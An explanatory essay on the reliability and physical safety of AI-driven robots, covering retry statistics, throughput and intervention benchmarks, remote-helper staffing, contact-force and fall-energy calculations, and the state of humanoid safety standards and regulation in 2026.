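The calculation above assumes that one mistake ruins the job. Suppose instead that the robot notices when a step has failed and tries it once more, with the same 98% chance of success. Both attempts fail only 0.04% of the time, so the chance of finishing all 50 steps rises from 36% to 98%. A robot that recovers from its mistakes can therefore be far more useful than you would expect from its success rate per attempt.

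Retrying only works if the robot can tell that it failed and the object is still intact and within reach. The second attempt also needs a fair chance of success. A robot that failed because its camera is dirty will probably fail again. If only half of retries succeed, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 61% of the time.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, checked whether failures came in streaks on a hobby robot arm they had built. One policy put a cube in a tray and another took it out again, for 51 minutes of robot time. The first policy succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts (62%) made right after its own failures and in 28 of 47 attempts (60%) overall, so a retry seemed about as likely to succeed as any other attempt. However, thirteen retries are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In an earlier session, the arm twice stopped one or two centimetres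 above the cube and failed to grasp it. The software would have repeated the same 48-second attempt indefinitely. At other times the arm knocked the cube out of reach, so retrying could not have helped.

Correlated failures make retries less useful, but they can make a long job more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot works perfectly except on the 2% of days when low sun blinds its cameras and it fails at everything. Its success rate per step is 98%, and it finishes a 50-step job on 98% of days. If its failures were independent, it would finish on only 36% of days. You have to run the whole job many times to find out whether a robot's failures are correlated or independent.

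### The rule of three

How many times is a matter of simple statistics. Suppose a robot's true failure rate is *f* and it completes *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that 95% confidence still allows is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

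*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three in statistics states that if a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a team therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which takes 100 hours for one task at two minutes per trial. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 4,700 trials.

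Robot researchers rarely run close to this many trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that they usually used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a failure rate of 14%, or about four failures a day for the home robot with 30 chores. Measuring a success rate to within five percentage points takes around 380 trials, and distinguishing two policies whose success rates differ by five points takes 600 to 1,500 trials of each.

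The experiments in these papers were mostly meant to test whether a new method works at all. Twenty trials can be enough for that if the improvement is large, but they can't show that a robot is ready for a customer.

The trials also have to resemble the work, because small changes in the setup can greatly affect how often a robot completes its task. When Arkhangelskiy put the camera and the bins on the same side of the robot instead of on opposite sides, the completion rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 shifted by 22 percentage points.

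### Throughput and time between interventions

A robot at work has to start each attempt from wherever the last one ended. Telrandhe and Sharma's cube-placing policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person set the cube down before each one. In continuous operation, with the cube left wherever the robot had last put it, the same policy succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts.

Two measures suit continuous work better than a success rate. Throughput is the number of tasks the robot completes per hour. Mean time between interventions is the average working time before a person has to step in. If a robot runs for *T* seconds, completes *N* tasks and needs *K* interventions, then

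throughput = 3,600*N*/*T* tasks per hour, and mean time between interventions = *T*/*K* seconds.

A buyer needs to know both a robot's throughput and how long it runs between interventions. A very slow robot can run for a long time without intervention because it attempts so little, and a fast one can have high throughput while someone stands beside it to pick up what it drops.

Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics, published the PhAIL benchmark in May 2026. It measures speed and failures together as a single arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned four policies on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. Software chose at random which policy ran next. The operator didn't know which policy was running and could intervene only by pressing the safety stop. For comparison, people controlled the same arm remotely in another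 396 runs.

The main score is the average time per item under human control divided by the average time under the policy's control. An item the robot loses counts as 240 seconds, so the score falls when the robot loses items as well as when it is slow.

| Controller | Average time per item | Speed relative to a person | Runs ended by a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, remotely | 10.5 s | 100% | not given |
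| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The best policies were about seven times slower than a person operating the same robot arm, on a task the policies had been trained on. A person using their own hands would presumably be faster still. Arkhangelskiy used each policy's standard training settings, so a company that tuned a policy for this one job could probably do better.

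Which policy ranks first also depends on the measure. GR00T N1.6 moves the largest share of items within 30 seconds, π0.5 has the highest speed relative to a person, and ACT most often moves a single item faster than the person does. ACT, a small and fairly old type of policy, tends either to succeed quickly or to take a very long time.

### An hour without resets

Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (February 2026) describes tests in which robots worked for an hour without a routine reset after each task. A humanoid upper body with two-finger grippers took an object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor. The company counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time on a task or an operator had to stop it. It compared its policy, Habilis-β, with π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

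| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | Time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary demonstrations | 19 | 46 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Continuous work and free play | 79 | 95 s | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary demonstrations | 33 | 54 s | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Continuous work and free play | 63 | 78 s | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Continuous work and free play, with slow movements shortened | 124 | 137 s | 82.7% |

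Tommoro's headline comparison is 124 tasks an hour against 19 for π0.5. The comparison is a little unfair, because π0.5 reached 79 when it was trained on the same kind of data. Tommoro ran the tests itself, and it tested each policy for only an hour.

The change in π0.5 is the more useful result. Ordinary demonstrations start from a tidy scene and stop at success. Tommoro instead recorded people doing the task repeatedly without a reset, and added recordings of them handling objects with no particular goal. This data exposes a policy to the awkward situations that continuous work produces, and the time between interventions doubled.

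Even the best of these robots needed help 26 times in the hour, so someone had to stand next to it, and that person could probably have packed the boxes faster.

Tommoro also tested the effect of speed in simulation. Shortening the slow movements raised throughput from 251 to 573 tasks an hour and cut the time between interventions from 72 to 39 seconds. Interventions still fell from about 20 to about 16 for every 100 completed tasks, because the faster robot completed more tasks between them. A company that pays for help by the hour might still prefer the slower robot, but one that cares about the cost of each packed box would choose the faster one.

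### How many robots can one person help?

Remote help can make an unreliable robot worth using if each helper looks after enough machines. Suppose a robot works for *m* minutes between requests and each request takes *r* minutes of a helper's time. The robot then occupies the helper for *r* minutes out of every *m* + *r*, so one helper can serve at most

(*m* + *r*)/*r* robots.

| Working time between requests | Length of each request | Most robots per helper |
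|---|---|---|
| 137 seconds, as with Habilis-β | 30 seconds | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 |
| 1 hour | 2 minutes | 31 |
| 8 hours | 2 minutes | 241 |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 17 |

The request lengths are illustrative. The last row shows that long repairs can cancel out the benefit of needing them less often. Ultra claims 96.4% autonomy in packing online orders. If that means 96.4% of working time, one helper could support at most 27 robots.

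These maximums leave the helper no spare time, so robots have to wait when their requests overlap. The standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines assumes that requests come at random and vary in length. If each robot works for an average of an hour between requests, and each request takes an average of two minutes, a robot in a group of 31 would wait about eight minutes for the helper to become free. In a group of 15, the wait would be about a minute and a half. If the helper costs $30 an hour, serving 15 robots adds $2 to the hourly cost of each, and serving five adds $6.

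Telrandhe and Sharma timed human interventions as well as counting them, which robot papers often don't do. With their simpler scheduling rule, each success took 50 seconds of robot time and 2.3 seconds of human time, so one person could in principle have looked after about 22 such arms. Under a second rule, human time rose to 10.4 seconds per success, largely because of a single repair that took 130 seconds. One bad incident can dominate the average, so a company can't estimate its staffing from a short trial.

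Some robot problems must be fixed in person. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for minor fixes, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. One such visit a week would add about $1,000 a year to the cost of a home robot. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis are profitable. The same seems likely for home robots, which will probably earn less per hour than a taxi.

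### When many machines ask at once

The figures for robots per helper assume that each robot runs into trouble independently of the others. This assumption failed for Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that a power cut, which at one point affected 130,000 customers, put out traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation first. Brooks takes this to mean that a person looks at the camera images and tells the car what to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

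Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, since the cars were doing what Waymo had designed them to do. But software also determines how often a car requests help, and Waymo changed this as part of its remedy, updating the fleet so that cars would have information about a power cut and act more decisively.

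A rough calculation shows how hard it is to staff for such a day. Brooks guesses that Waymo had 1,000 cars on the road. If each car drove for an hour between requests for help, and each request took two minutes to handle, about 32 helpers could just keep up. If a power cut reduced that hour to five minutes, the company would need about 286. These request rates are invented, but no company would want to pay hundreds of extra helpers whom it needs only during a power cut.

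The order in which helpers respond to robots can matter too. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. A remote system that treats each car separately may handle this badly.

Home robots would block less traffic, and most could stop and wait. A robot carrying washing can put it down, but one frying onions needs a safe way to finish or turn off the hob without help, especially since a power cut or broken internet connection could leave it unable to reach its helpers when it needs them. A faulty software update could also give every robot in a fleet the same problem at once.

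### How far practice raises reliability

Demonstrations alone rarely get a robot to 99% reliability. Recap, Physical Intelligence's trial-and-error method, roughly halved failures on the hardest tasks, but cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% takes between six and seven halvings.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) reports much larger gains. The researchers used up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots and started with policies already trained on human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised without further guidance, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and put the objects back.

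When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains the policy more heavily on what those robots did next. A robot that keeps misplacing a charger can learn from another robot that was in nearly the same position and placed the charger correctly.

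The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had taken no part in the practice.

| Task | Robots practising | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

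The average failure rate fell from 19% to 2.7%. The policies' success rate was also nearly 17 percentage points higher than that of six human teleoperators on the same tasks. This is strong evidence that practice can make a robot much more reliable at a particular job. Packing the phone box takes two to three minutes and involves placing five items and closing the lid, so it is a reasonable stand-in for some factory work.

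More robots generally helped, but practice with eight made the packing policy worse than before, and practice with 16 raised its success rate only to 86.7%. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also produced more data. The study doesn't show whether a few robots practising for longer would do as well. Without the search for similar moments, the policy from 16 robots succeeded only 64.2% of the time.

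The researchers also compared their method with their own version of Recap, which averaged 11.5 points lower. They gave it only one round of training, so the result is weak evidence of how well Physical Intelligence's system would have done.

The results still fall well short of 99.9%. Two failures in 120 trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 94% to 99.5%. The test robots were also the same model as the others and did the same tasks at similar tables. Nobody has shown that this kind of practice would help a robot pack a different product or work in a different building.

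Operators also had to judge and reset each of the 9,834 attempts that the 96 robots made in a single day. There were 30 equipment faults, such as lost network connections and failed sensors, in 660 robot-hours of operation. The faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time because the other robots kept working. But at one fault per 22 robot-hours, a home robot that works three hours a day would have about one fault a week, and a household has no spare robots or technicians. Four of the robots stopped within two minutes of each other when computer memory ran out, which was similar to Waymo's problem but on a smaller scale.

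If a fleet of robots has to practise every job for a day, robots will become reliable one job at a time. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues tested whether practice on many tasks at once carries over to others in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026). They compared two ways of learning from practice. In one, the policy imitates its own successful attempts. In the other, a second network, called a critic, learns to predict how well each possible action will turn out, and the policy favours the actions the critic rates highly.

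Both methods carried over to tasks the robot had not practised, and the critic carried over much better. The improvement grew with the number and variety of practice tasks. This matters for general-purpose robots because no robot can practise every chore in every home. But the policy must already succeed at its practice tasks some of the time, and the new tasks must be related to the old ones. Better performance on unfamiliar tasks is also far from 99% reliability on them.

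### What homes, warehouses and factories need

There is no single success rate at which a robot becomes useful, and there doesn't seem to be an accepted figure for any of these three places. A simple calculation gives a starting point. If a success saves *v* minutes of somebody's time and a failure costs *c* minutes, the robot saves time on average when its success rate is above

*c*/(*c* + *v*).

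Suppose a robot saves its owner ten minutes each time it does a chore successfully. If each failure takes five minutes to fix, the robot breaks even at a success rate of 33%. If each failure breaks a vase that the owner would have to work 20 hours to replace, it breaks even at 99.2%. These figures leave out the price of the robot and the time spent watching it. An owner who has to watch the robot for the whole chore saves no time, even if it never fails. Injuries don't belong in this calculation, and the parts of a robot that prevent them have to meet much stricter limits on failure.

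Household chores therefore require different levels of reliability. A robot that folds towels correctly 90% of the time could be useful, but one that carries hot soup correctly 99% of the time would be dangerous. A robot would be much more useful if it could predict which chores it was likely to fail at, because its owner could then let it do the others unsupervised.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied what people without robotics training want to know before they give a robot a new chore. They recruited 112 people online and 14 in person. In the online study, they showed participants real success rates, descriptions of typical failures and videos from published robot tests. People used success rates much as experts would, trusting the robot more when the rate was higher, but they also valued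 the descriptions of failures, which researchers report less often. A robot that picks up the wrong bottle one time in five calls for different precautions than one that drops the bottle just as often. The study did not measure what success rate people would accept at home. Figure's robots recently achieved 56% in homes, by the company's own count.

Warehouses can tolerate frequent failures if each one does little harm. Customers use Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters even though they drop a package a few times an hour, because a dropped parcel usually survives and staff nearby can pick it up. Throughput matters more here. PhAIL found that the best policies worked at about a seventh of human speed, which may be a bigger obstacle than their safety stops. A slow robot can still pay for itself if it is cheap and can work all night unattended.

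Of the three, factories need the most reliable robots, because one robot's failure can stop the machines that depend on it. If 20 robots work in a line with no stock of parts between them, and each is available 99% of the time, the whole line runs only 82% of the time. At the pace of BMW's pilot, about one part every 50 seconds, a robot that failed on 1% of parts would cause a problem every 83 minutes, which would probably be intolerable on a production line. A robot that failed on 0.1% of parts would cause a problem every 14 hours, which might be acceptable if a worker could fix it in a minute.

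Most public measurements come from test stations or from companies reporting on their own products. PhAIL tests a warehouse task in a laboratory, Tommoro imitated a packing line for an hour, and the fleet study used tabletops. None of these tests is long enough to establish the reliability a factory would want. The rule of three applies to time as well as to trials. If interventions happen at random, showing that a robot averages at least 100 hours between them takes about 300 hours of work without one.

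## What must a robot satisfy to work safely around people?

A robot can hit someone with an arm, crush a hand against a worktop, drop a pan of hot oil or fall over. It can also do harm while moving slowly and gently, for example by pouring bleach into a bucket of ammonia cleaner and producing toxic gas.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots that use their hands for long jobs, divides safety into four parts. Physical safety means not injuring people or breaking things. Procedural safety means doing the steps in a workable order, such as turning off the hob before wiping it. Operational safety means stopping when it is no longer reasonable to carry on unaided. Semantic safety concerns instructions that are hazardous or that the robot misunderstands. A misunderstanding can stay hidden for a long time. For example, a robot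 that misreads a label at the start of a cleaning job does nothing visibly wrong until it pours the contents. Kim and colleagues accept reliability as evidence of safety only if it relates to a particular hazard.

### Keeping people at a distance

Factories have traditionally protected people by keeping them away from robots. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes accidents from 1979, 1981 and 1984 in which that separation failed. In 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan had a fault, and Robert Williams climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand. A robot that was still running struck and killed him. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, climbed over a safety fence instead of opening its gate, which would have cut the power, and a robot arm pushed him into another machine. The 1984 victim had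 entered a robot's working area to clear scrap metal. None of the robots could detect that a person was there.

Fences work well when people respect them, but they rule out most general-purpose work, such as tidying a living room. BMW added barriers for its pilot of Figure's robots, and humanoids from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

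Sensors can replace the fence if the robot always stops before a person reaches it. The minimum distance between them is then

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *C*.

Here *v*ₕ is the speed at which the person approaches, *t*ᵣ is the time the system takes to detect the person and order a stop, and *t*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. The robot moves towards the person at speed *v*ᵣ until it begins to brake, and covers a distance *d*ₛ while braking. *C* is a margin for sensor error and for an outstretched arm. ISO 13855, a standard for placing safety sensors, uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking person.

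Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds, covering 0.2 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres,

*S* = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

Suppose a humanoid walks at the same speed but needs 1.5 seconds to stop without falling, covering 0.75 metres as it does. The distance rises to 3.6 metres, mostly because the person keeps walking while the robot stops. Many kitchens are narrower than that. These stopping times are illustrative, but any robot that needs an extra step or two to stop will need far more space than an arm on a table.

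### Limiting the force of contact

A home robot will have to come within 3.6 metres of people, so it also needs to be able to touch them without hurting them. An energy balance gives the highest safe speed.

Suppose part of a robot with mass *m*_R hits part of a person with mass *m*_H at relative speed *v*. If both can move freely, the energy available to compress the body is ½*μv*², where *μ* is the reduced mass,

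*μ* = *m*_R*m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H).

The calculation treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. Compressing it by a distance *x* takes a force *F* = *kx* and stores energy ½*kx*², which equals *F*²/(2*k*). At the moment of greatest compression, all the available energy is in the spring:

½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), so *v* = *F*/√(*kμ*).

*v* is the highest speed at which the robot may hit a person if the force they feel is to stay at or below *F*. This speed limit is lower for a heavier robot or a stiffer body part.

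ISO published values for this calculation in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. For the chest, *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre and *m*_H is 40 kilograms. The limit is 140 newtons for sustained pressure and twice that, 280 newtons, for a brief blow. If the moving part of a robot arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, then *μ* is 8 kilograms and

*v* = 280/√(25,000 × 8) = 0.63 metres per second.

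That is a little under half of walking speed, so an arm can still do useful work at that speed. But if a whole 80-kilogram humanoid walked into someone as a single rigid mass, the limit would be 0.34 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it would press on the chest with about 820 newtons, nearly three times the allowed force.

A hand on a worktop is at greater risk than a chest in open space, because it can't move away. For the hand, the specification gives a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a mass of 0.6 kilograms and the same force limits. The 10-kilogram arm could hit a free hand at up to 1.4 metres per second. If the worktop holds the hand still, *μ* becomes 10 kilograms and the lower limit of 140 newtons applies, so the permitted speed falls to 0.16 metres per second. A robot that works beside people at a counter would have to make many of its downward movements very slowly.

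The formula applies to a blunt robot holding nothing. If the robot is holding a knife, a force that would barely hurt through a padded palm will drive the blade into someone. The values also come from a workplace specification, but in a home the robot's hands may be level with a toddler's head.

A limit on force also conflicts with some of the work people most want from robots. Holding up half the weight of a 70-kilogram patient takes about 340 newtons, well above the chest's sustained limit. A carer spreads such a force over a large area and applies it slowly. A robot could do the same, but its safety would then depend on where and how it holds the patient, so a simple cap on force would not be enough.

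### Why cutting the power can cause a fall

All industrial and warehouse robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, as Brooks explains in his January 2026 scorecard. This works for a welding arm because its brakes hold it still. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so pressing the button may make it fall on someone nearby. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint that such a robot "can fall over and crush you." A flat battery or a broken cable can also make it fall.

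Brooks faced a milder form of the problem with Baxter, a stationary humanoid torso that his company Rethink Robotics sold to factories. People often had a hand or a leg under Baxter's arms, which would have dropped on them when the power went off. His engineers designed a circuit that needed no power and used the current from each turning motor to brake it strongly, so the arms could not fall quickly. He thinks that a similar solution may exist for legs but has yet to be invented. Braking the joints would not be enough, because a humanoid whose joints locked in the middle of a stride would be left on one foot and could fall over.

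An alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot kneels or sits before switching off. Engineers already use controlled stops on other machines. But the robot's motors, sensors and balance software must keep working for the second or two it takes to kneel, so they all become part of the safety system. If the balance software caused the emergency, the robot can't rely on it to kneel.

### The energy of a falling humanoid

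A robot of mass *m* whose centre of mass is at height *h* releases energy *mgh* when it falls flat, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes an 80-kilogram humanoid called 4NE1. If the robot is 1.8 metres tall and its centre of mass is halfway up, then

*E* = 80 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 700 joules.

The fall releases about 450 times the energy stored in a blow to the chest at the 280-newton limit, which is *F*²/(2*k*), or about 1.6 joules. Most of the fall's energy would normally go into the floor and the robot's body, but even 1% of it would be more than four times the energy of a blow at the limit.

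A falling robot also moves fast. If we model it as a uniform rod of length *L* that pivots at its feet, its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), which is 7.3 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. From a slight lean, the fall takes a little over a second, so someone standing next to the robot has hardly any time to step away.

Brooks adds a second danger, which is that a falling humanoid can swing its legs hard into whatever is nearby. Human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next, whereas current humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into their legs. If the robot recovers its balance, the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it falls, they still have that energy. Brooks was once too close to Agility's humanoid Digit when it fell, and he advises people to stay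 at least three metres from any full-size walking robot.

He also warns against judging large humanoids by small ones. If every length in a robot grows by a factor *s*, its mass grows by *s*³, and he concludes that a robot twice the size needs eight times the energy. He is right that the energy rises steeply, but his figure is too low for a fall, because the centre of mass is also *s* times higher and *mgh* grows by *s*⁴. A robot twice as tall releases 16 times the energy when it falls, and one 50% taller releases 5.1 times as much, compared with 3.4 under his rule. He starts from *F* = *ma*, which gives the *s*³ growth in force, but energy is force times distance, and the distance grows too. His rule is correct for a limb that swings at the same speed as a smaller one.

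In the January scorecard, Brooks says the danger grows roughly as the cube of the robot's weight, so doubling the weight would multiply the danger by about eight. This is much steeper than the growth of energy in a fall. For robots of the same shape, that energy grows as *m*^(4/3), so doubling the weight multiplies it by about 2.5.

Real robots roughly follow this pattern, though they are not exact scale models of each other. Unitree's G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, so its fall releases roughly 230 joules if its centre of mass is also halfway up. The 80-kilogram robot releases about three times as much, which is between the 2.5 times predicted by the *s*³ rule and the 3.5 times predicted by the *s*⁴ rule. So feeling safe beside a small humanoid is little evidence that a large one is safe. People may also be too relaxed about the small one, since its fall still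 releases more than 100 times the energy of the permitted blow to the chest.

### Lighter bodies, wheels and controlled falls

Many manufacturers are making humanoids lighter. At the same height, halving the mass halves the energy of a fall. A soft covering lowers the combined stiffness *k*, and halving *k* raises the permitted contact speed by about 40%. Neither change comes close to removing a 450-fold excess, though both should make injuries less severe. Brooks objects that light robots can't carry much and aren't strong enough to support an elderly person. Stronger motors would only partly solve this, because when a 70-kilogram person stumbles and grabs a 30-kilogram robot, both are likely to fall, however strong the robot's arms are.

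Wheels avoid most of the problem. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base and mounts long arms above it. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint that the robot "will not fall." This is the company's own claim, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. Suppose the base weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres from the nearest edge of the wheelbase. Ignoring the weight of the arms, a robot reaching 0.7 metres beyond that edge would tip only if it picked up more than about 26 kilograms. An emergency stop can therefore cut its power, as on an ordinary industrial robot. However, the robot can't climb stairs, and a fast stop on a slope or a wheel caught on a kerb could still tip it.

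A two-legged robot could instead fall in a less dangerous way. Neura's founder, David Reger, says its 4NE1 robot first tries to recover its balance when it detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, and collapses onto itself if it can't. This releases as much energy as toppling over but should confine it to a small patch of floor. A convincing test would have to include falls in mid-stride, with a load, with a dead joint and on stairs, where a robot that collapses onto itself may still tumble to the bottom.

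Some companies think discussions of robot safety overlook the dangers of the work itself. Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for construction sites, factories and mines, and its chief executive, Wei Ding, points out that people already get hurt working near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. If a robot works there alone, nobody needs to be within three metres of it, so a fall would damage equipment rather than injure someone. This is a good argument for using humanoids at hazardous sites, but it doesn't apply in homes, where people will be near the robot.

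Agility is more optimistic than Brooks about robots sharing space with people. A commenter on his 2025 essay, apparently from the company, defended cages as normal practice and called 24 months a conservative timeline for a humanoid to work safely outside one in an industrial setting, which would mean about September 2027. Brooks questioned whether the timeline was conservative.

### Standards and law at the end of 2026

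Manufacturers have no finished standard written for certifying balancing humanoids. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main robot safety standards, but each one leaves out part of what a humanoid does.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around; consumer products | Published, revised in 2025 |
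| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial sites | Published |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance actively, at industrial sites | Homes and public places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The current ISO 10218-1, which dates from February 2025, doesn't cover places open to the public or to people of all ages (ISO, 2025). Part 2 of the standard now includes the contact limits that ISO first published in ISO/TS 15066. According to BSI, the British standards body, a new standard is necessary because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 doesn't address robots in industrial settings. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but that one excludes balancing robots as well.

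ISO's new draft standard covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". This includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on two wheels, however many arms they have. The standard avoids the word "humanoid" because the industry can't agree on a definition. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person entirely controls, as well as hazards from handling dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

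ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working to publish the standard in about May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave this schedule in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* and called it fast for a standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version, on which work began in January 2026. A second part, on installing these robots at a particular site, will follow separately.

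Standards are voluntary, as Franklin says, but customers and regulators can insist on them. A company can therefore sell a balancing robot before 2028, but it will have to make its own safety case for the robot or borrow from standards that fit it poorly. ISO 25785-1 will not cover humanoids in homes, since the draft refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for places outside industry.

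From 20 January 2027, robots sold in the European Union must also comply with Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines for homes as well as workplaces. Manufacturers must assess the risks and meet a list of essential safety requirements. They usually show that they have done so by following a standard the EU has recognized for the purpose. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It isn't clear whether that phrase covers robot policies that stop learning before they leave the factory, as many do. A company could avoid the question by keeping machine learning out of its robots' safety functions.

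American regulators are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, asked the public eight questions about humanoid robots at work, including which hazards deserve the most attention and which tests would show how safe they are in realistic conditions. The agency is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, and its notice proposes no rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026).

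China has been faster to draft rules. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes a framework of national standards for humanoids, released at the end of February 2026. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. On 2 December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots and users to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. The proposal is mainly about privacy and emotional dependence, so it would not set a limit on how hard a robot may bump into someone.

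### Failure rates for safety functions

A robot needs safety functions to keep it within its limits, such as stopping when someone comes too close. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions by how often they may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unavailable when someone needs it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Equivalent average time between them |
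|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 333,000 hours |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million hours |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 million hours |

Level d has long been the usual requirement for industrial robots. Engineers show that an emergency stop qualifies by calculating its failure rate, rather than by running it for a million hours. They start from known failure rates for relays, sensors and chips, then add a second channel and automatic checks. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and an hourly check stops the robot when it finds a fault. The chance that both channels fail independently in the same hour is one in ten billion. A shared cause, such as overheating, is more likely to disable both. If 2% of failures affect both channels, the function fails about twice in ten million hours, which is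 well within level d.

This method doesn't work for a learned policy. A relay fails because it wears out, and tests on thousands of relays show how quickly that happens. A neural network running on perfect hardware can still make a dangerous movement because its training data didn't include, say, a child crawling under a blanket, and nobody has a failure rate for that. A second copy of the network doesn't help, since it will make the same mistake. A differently trained network might, but its training data may lack the same kind of example.

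Testing alone would take too long. By the rule of three, showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours of testing without one. A single robot would need 342 years, and a thousand robots working day and night would need 125 days. A large company might be able to afford that, but the result would apply only to that version of the policy in places like the ones where it was tested. After a major update, the company would have to start again or show that the update couldn't have made anything worse.

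Present policies are probably far from such a rate. Suppose a robot does 20 short tasks an hour and fails at 1% of them, and one failure in a thousand is dangerous. It would then do something dangerous once every 5,000 hours on average, 200 times too often for level d. Nobody has measured the share of failures that are dangerous, so the true figure could be much better or much worse.

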